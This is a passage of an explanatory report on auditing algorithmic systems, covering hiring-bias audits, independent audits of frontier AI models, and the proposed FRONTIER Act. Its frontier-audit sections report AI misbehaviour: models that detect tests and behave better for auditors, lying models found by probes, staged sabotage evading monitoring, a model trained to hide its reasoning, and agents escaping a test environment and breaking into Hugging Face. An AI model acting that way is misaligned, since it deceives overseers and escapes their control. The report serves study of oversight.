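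Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same for both races. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but from different groups of people. ProPublica measured how many of the defendants who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured how many of the flagged defendants reoffended.

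The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the two measures conflict. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. These are linked by an identity:

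FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

The identity follows from counting people. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
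| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The developer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting one of the other measures differ, unless the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. The Broward County figures fit the identity relating these measures. The base rates there were about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and combining these with each group's positive predictive value and false negative rate gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent.

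The identity does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. It takes the base rates as given, and the Florida data recorded new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured gap in base rates is larger than the real one. Judging fairness also requires deciding which error matters more. A judge who jails people because a tool flagged them has strong reasons to worry about false positives, while a charity that uses a similar score to offer extra help might worry more about the people it misses.

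If an audit law only required companies to "test for bias", a company could pick whichever measure made its product look best. New York avoided this by prescribing one formula. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that New York's rules still leave auditors to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

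### What happened in New York

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for the other employers, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it, so they could not conclude that these employers were breaking the law.

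The cause is the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives its score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 35 percent and experience 25 percent, so it must have the software audited. The other gives the score 33 percent, the interview 34 percent and experience 33 percent, so it needs no audit. Each company decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

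Employers also have a reason to prefer that answer, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths guideline. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Yet in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Employers may have been withholding bad results, though the published reports alone are not enough to prove it.

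Gerchick and colleagues found less favourable results in a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, gathered by November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because a report can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ones can affect many audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons involving race, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

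Many of the audits were poor evidence of whether the tools discriminated. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. Auditors may also pool records from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to have posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools, so an applicant to one of them could not tell what results the software had produced at that company. More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which the definition rules out, because the auditors had not used the most selected group as the baseline.

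The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

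The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these audits, still expect stricter enforcement. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money and staff, and a new data analysis division.

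More inspectors could improve the published audits, but they would still need a company's internal records to show that it had wrongly exempted itself from the law. A broader definition, such as any tool whose score a recruiter sees, would make those records unnecessary in most cases. So would requiring every large employer to file a statement of which tools it uses and why it considers them exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions.

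The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that avoided them even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because nobody audits the human recruiters who replaced the tools.

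### Testing without the owner's consent

Researchers could detect discrimination long before employers had to publish anything. In a paired test, two people who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, apply for the same flat or job, and the researcher repeats this many times and compares the answers. In a well-known version from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and similar résumés with typically Black names 6.45 percent, an impact ratio of 0.67. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain this gap, although they might explain one found in a New York audit.

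*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) describes how Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted the audit method to algorithms in 2014. Their proposals ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with a system and recording how it treats them. Testing a system through its users needs no permission from the owner, although a website's terms of service may forbid fake accounts. In 2020 a federal court in Washington held that it would not be a crime under the federal computer fraud law for researchers to break such terms to test job sites for discrimination.

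*Gender Shades* (2018), an outside audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of this gap. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of them. The comparison suggests that publicly naming the three companies helped bring their error rates down.

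Outside tests avoid the main weakness of Local Law 144, which is that companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. But the tester usually sees only one stage of a process. A researcher can count callbacks but can't easily tell whether the software or the recruiter rejected a résumé. Kun defines accountability as the power to obtain information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Researchers can obtain some information and publicise it, but they need a regulator, a court or customers embarrassed by the findings for the rest.

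### When a language model screens the applicants

General-purpose models have made paired testing much faster, since a researcher can submit thousands of altered résumés in an afternoon. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applied the method to applications for teaching jobs in an American school district and found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

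Later audits differ on which groups the models favour. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similar men but marked Black men down. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, however, models favoured Black candidates. The two teams used different models, job descriptions and instructions, any of which could account for the difference.

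An audit's result can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of matched résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Every model chose the woman more often. When models rated the résumés one at a time, women's average scores were only negligibly higher. Most models also tended to prefer the candidate listed first in the prompt. A recruiter who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore create a disparity between ethnic groups whose surnames begin with different letters, even if the model ignored ethnicity.

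Karvonen and Marks found that realistic detail had a similar effect. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate had seemed to remove the bias, but the bias returned when they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A stricter cut-off alone can lower an impact ratio, as the bell-curve example showed, but the added text may also have changed how the models judged people.

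A conventional scoring formula gives the same applicant the same score until someone changes the formula, so an annual audit describes something reasonably stable. With a language model, an impact ratio applies only to a particular combination of model version, instructions, job description, order of candidates and cut-off. An employer with five job templates, two ways of presenting candidates and three cut-offs has 30 combinations. An auditor who tests one and reports a ratio of 0.92 has shown little about the other 29, and the employer could search for the combination with the best ratio. If the auditor tests all 30, a few ratios may fall below 0.8 by chance.

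An audit can still be useful if the auditor records the exact configuration, repeats the paired test with reasonable variations and publishes the range of results. The employer would then have to order a new test whenever it changed the instructions or the developer replaced the model. The employer could also calculate impact ratios every month from its actual decisions, which reflect the prompts its recruiters used. These figures would come too late to help people it had already rejected, but they would not depend on an auditor guessing the right prompt.

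They would also include the recruiters' own influence, which matters because people tend to follow a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of each race equally often when the system's recommendations favored no race, but followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time when they strongly favored one.

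All these audits begin with a known use. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits, like the laws, concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. It instead looks for disparities across a sample of everyday activities, and examines whether the largest ones are those people most want fixed. A general-purpose model has many uses, so someone has to choose which to audit before calculating any ratio. Local Law 144 does not involve the developer in that choice because it places duties only on employers.

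### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Local Law 144 relied partly on the threat that a bad ratio would lead to a federal case, and that threat has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, arguing that the rules push employers to consider race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, then decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

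The order did not repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into the employment statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they must pay for their own lawyers and statisticians. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide group to pursue a claim that screening software from the company Workday disadvantaged applicants over 40. New York's audits would not have revealed such a pattern because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

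States can also act on their own. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and has prohibited its discriminatory use. The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. Illinois employers therefore have a reason to calculate their impact ratios, even though they don't have to publish them as New York employers do.

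## Independent audits of frontier models

A bias auditor in New York City examines tools with a known use, hiring, and applies a formula that the city prescribes. An auditor of a frontier model usually has no known use or prescribed formula to work from, and must decide which dangerous abilities to look for and what would count as evidence that the developer has them under control. American developers have so far given auditors access voluntarily and largely on the developers' own terms. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

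### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine the model itself, its safeguards, the organisation that runs it, and the developer's public claims. Suppose a developer reports that its new model poses little risk of helping anyone carry out a large cyberattack. The auditor can test the model by giving it hacking tasks, preferably using a version without the usual refusals. The auditor can test the safeguards by disguising harmful requests and counting how many get past the filters.

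An auditor examining the organisation checks whether staff ran the tests that the developer promised in its safety framework, and whether anyone had the authority to delay the release. The auditor checks the public claims by comparing the published report with the evidence behind it. A developer can do well on one part of the audit and badly on another. For example, its current model might be unable to complete any of the hacking tasks, but if its managers ignore the framework, the main concern is the next model.

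People often call evaluations "audits" when they fall well short of one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that it audited neither. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release the models.

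### Levels of access

An auditor with the lowest level of access can only send the model queries and read the replies, as a customer would. This can prove that a model does something, such as favouring some job applicants over others, but it is weaker evidence that a model never does it. The auditor also has to trust that the replies come from the model the public uses. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly than on the road.

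The next level is access to the model's internals. While a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. An auditor who can read them may find signs that a model is treating a statement as false while asserting it. An auditor with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which shows what a thief could do with it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read this reasoning.

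Documents and staff provide evidence that auditors cannot get by querying a model. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, in a checklist, the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Such an audit still relies on the developer's honesty, because reviewers cannot ask for documents they do not know exist.

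Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company, reduces this problem. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### How much access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access, so it helps to know when an auditor could manage with less. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits in which they already knew the right answers. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and measured how well it did.

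For two of the tasks, the score measured how well the probe separated dishonest responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| The probe's task | What helped most | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and a larger probe | Each reduced the average error by up to 0.10; internal access reduced it by at most 0.03 |
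| Detect a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input | Internal access | 0.50 with predictions alone, whatever the number of queries; access to the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06 |
| Detect lies told by a language model | Access to one hidden layer | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer; 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer; 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

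The first result makes sense because a gap between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can measure it. A substituted response looks like any other prediction, so the probe could detect it only from numbers inside the model that still carried traces of the input. A regulator could therefore allow a bias auditor more queries in exchange for less access, but this would not work for an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating.

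For lie detection, almost all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. A developer might therefore be able to give an auditor enough access to detect lies without handing over the whole model. The amount of access needed also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model could require too little access for another.

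The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In that data, the models lied because someone had instructed them to. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on such lies but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question. More data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the training lies. Auditors of frontier models face the same difficulty, because they worry most about a kind of deception that nobody has recorded yet.

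These figures are unsuitable for a statute. The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used openly available language models with at most 72 billion parameters. "Compute" in the study meant the size of the probe, but running a frontier model during an audit can also require a lot of computing. The study is better evidence that access rules should depend on what the auditor is trying to find out.

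### What clean tests can prove

Even with unlimited queries, an auditor can rule out only failures above a certain rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this chance to 5 percent:

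(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. If people use the model a billion times, that still allows

0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures.

The true number of failures may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but 10,000 clean tests cannot show this. To lower the limit from 300,000 to 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the auditor would need three million clean tests. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit from 0.03 to about 0.047 percent.

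The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor produced the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the limit would then be closer to 3 percent. Attackers try variations until one works, rather than choosing prompts at random, and may then publish the successful prompt for thousands of others to copy. Needham and colleagues found that some models could often distinguish tests from real conversations, and such models may behave better for the auditor than for the public.

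Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems, so auditors combine testing with other evidence. They can pay skilled attackers to break the safeguards and report how many hours it took. They can also retrain the model to perform as well as possible on a dangerous task. If the retrained model still fails, how often the original model refuses the task matters much less.

### What outside reviewers have found

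METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed published examples. METR (2026) examined the section on the danger of models automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to the report, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could follow the exchange between the reviewer and the company.

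METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

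METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because if the risk is low due to the models' limited ability, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic would need new evidence for each model. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, which an outsider with only the public report could not have discovered.

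Outside reviewers had much less freedom after a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. In July, METR published a proposal on the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require.

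AI companies can also refuse to let governments test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

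### Who controls what reviewers publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication.

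*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its relationships. It said that evaluators it already works with choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve entire reports, that it normally removes confidential details, and that reviewers can tell readers if the cuts were large.

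The companies have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that other information, such as how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. It proposes showing evaluators the material in confidence and letting them publish their evidence and reasoning. The companies also fear that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. Evaluators are also attractive targets for hackers. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

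Two of the precautions under discussion would make audits harder. One is to have company employees watch evaluators at work, which might discourage other employees from speaking frankly to the evaluators. The other is to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but few people have the necessary skills, and an evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards has nothing to compare them with.

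Audits would benefit from separating control over which facts are disclosed from control over the conclusions. Suppose an evaluator stages 40 attempts at sabotage and the developer's monitoring misses 12 of them. The developer has a good argument for withholding the 12 methods, since publishing them would teach people how to evade the monitoring. It has a much weaker argument for withholding the number, and none for changing the evaluator's opinion that the monitoring is poor. METR's Frontier Risk Report roughly followed this division. The four companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

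The division doesn't settle every case. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, an evaluator may need to explain that a training method taught the model to hide its reasoning, when the developer wants to keep that method from competitors. If the two sides disagree and no law applies, the developer can refuse to let the evaluator back.

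### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give some auditors a legal right of access. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed it from their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft already included "independent verification organizations". According to *What They're Saying*, a release from Trahan's office, the sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text in response to comments.

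The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets up two kinds of audit. The table is based on this version of the bill.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
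| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Auditor | A competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Timing | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Limits on access | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require work on its premises | Security rules must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
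| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, with a procedure for challenging redactions |

The largest developers would need both a compliance audit and verification. Under the state laws described earlier, a developer can set a lax threshold and truthfully report meeting it. A compliance audit alone would leave that gap open, but a verifier could object to the threshold itself. Verification would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

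The verifier's standard is hard to apply because it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, or $130 million at about $13 million per death, roughly the value that American transport regulators use. A popular model could easily produce larger benefits. If the chance were one in 100, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, or $13 billion. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the probability by that factor of 100.

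#### Licensing the verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels and would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

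The Under Secretary would revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

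Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a prescribed test. But competition could also reward leniency, because the developer chooses which licensed verifier to hire. The threat of losing a licence is a weak check if licences are revoked only after a disaster, since a careless verifier might work for ten years before one occurs. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to test whether an earlier finding can be reproduced.

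The payment rules are incomplete. For the compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. The verification section has no such rule about payment and leaves conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days.

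#### What the public and officials would see

A verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government sees it. The report would have to disclose any significant limits on the verifier's access. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.

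The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and other protected information from the public version, but would have to describe what it removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad. A verifier could not stop a release, but it would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

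The rules for compliance audits are less clear. One clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to clarify some auditing provisions. The advocacy group ARI criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission would matter for audits too, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the auditor that a document is missing.

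#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pushed for a September committee session to amend and vote on it, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted new rules on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. That month, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI, announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

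The provisions described here are from July, because Trahan's November release, carried by Targeted News Service, did not include the full text of her update. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed with its present preemption clause, it would displace the audit requirement in Illinois.

### Lessons from financial and bias audits

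The longest experience with mandatory private audits comes from company accounting. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and inspect audit firms.

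| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Verification under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of the company's independent directors | Usually the employer or the software vendor | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the employer or the vendor | The bill does not specify |
| Standards | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | One prescribed formula | The verifier's approved plan and federal minimum requirements |
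| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB, through regular inspections | No regular inspector | The Under Secretary, who can repeat assessments and revoke licences |

Financial auditors have a large advantage over auditors of frontier models because they can check much of what a company reports against outside records. If a company claims to have $40 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance. There is no comparable record of whether a model would deceive its developer. Anthropic engaged Accenture in September, although Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards for the work existed yet. Huo (2026) also reported widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

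#### Who should write the standards

Developers could fill the gap through their own standards body. They know the systems best, employ many of the people who can design good tests, and could revise a standard within weeks of discovering a new kind of failure. A shared standard would also let readers compare results across companies, and common confidentiality rules would spare evaluators from negotiating a new contract each time.

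US accountants once had a similar arrangement, in which their professional institute wrote the auditing standards and member firms reviewed one another's work. After Enron, Congress gave both tasks to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for audits of listed companies. An AI industry body would have an even closer interest in the outcome, because the companies being audited would write the tests. It could reasonably draft technical methods, such as how to record a model's configuration or how long testers should spend trying to bypass its safeguards. But a public regulator would have to decide what result is good enough, because that depends on how much risk other people should bear.

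Bias audits show that a precise standard is not sufficient either. Auditors have applied New York's formula to poor data and have sometimes used the wrong baseline. A frontier standard that required 10,000 test prompts, for instance, would give developers a reason to look for an auditor whose prompts were easy.

#### Liability and payment

Investors can sue a financial auditor over negligent or dishonest work, within limits. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, because a verifier that earns a few million dollars in fees could not insure itself against billions in damages. But a negligent verifier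 would then lose only its licence and reputation, so the Under Secretary's inspections would have to be strict.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid also matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

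Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, according to Stanciuc. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could add the cost of verification to that fee and have the Under Secretary assign the verifiers. Repeated measurements would be harder to adopt for frontier models, because a second inspector can take another sample from a chimney in an hour, while a second team of evaluators might need months inside the company.

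## Documentation, public registers and government filing

An audit covers a limited period, and most people who deal with an algorithmic system never see one. They depend on what the developer or deployer writes down. A hospital that buys a triage tool needs to know whether it works on patients like its own. A resident may want to know whether her city uses software to choose which homes to inspect and, if so, whom to complain to. An official with the power to block a product needs evidence the company would keep from its competitors. The buyer, the public and the state usually get separate documents.

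### Documents for the buyer

Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, listing the conditions under which it works. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for the data used to train models. The people who assemble a dataset would explain why they made it, who paid for it, what each record contains and which groups are missing. They would also describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and say whether the people in it consented, which uses it suits and who will correct errors.

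In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document of a page or two for trained models. The document has nine sections, shown here with invented entries for a hiring tool.

| Section | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, version, date and type of model | Version 2.1, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable purposes | Ranking applicants for office jobs, not choosing staff to dismiss |
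| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change the results | Age, sex, language of the application |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the cut-off used | Agreement with expert recruiters at a cut-off of 60 |
| Evaluation data | The test records and why the developer chose them | 8,000 applications to 12 employers |
| Training data | The records that shaped the model | 90,000 applications, mostly from Germany |
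| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Rejects 15% of suitable applicants under 40 and 27% of those over 40 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and risks to people | Gaps in employment may reveal illness |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps in the testing | Not tested on applications in French |

An employer with many older applicants could rule out this tool just by reading its card. The paper's own example was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its card showed that the model mistakenly detected smiles more often in older men than in other groups, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

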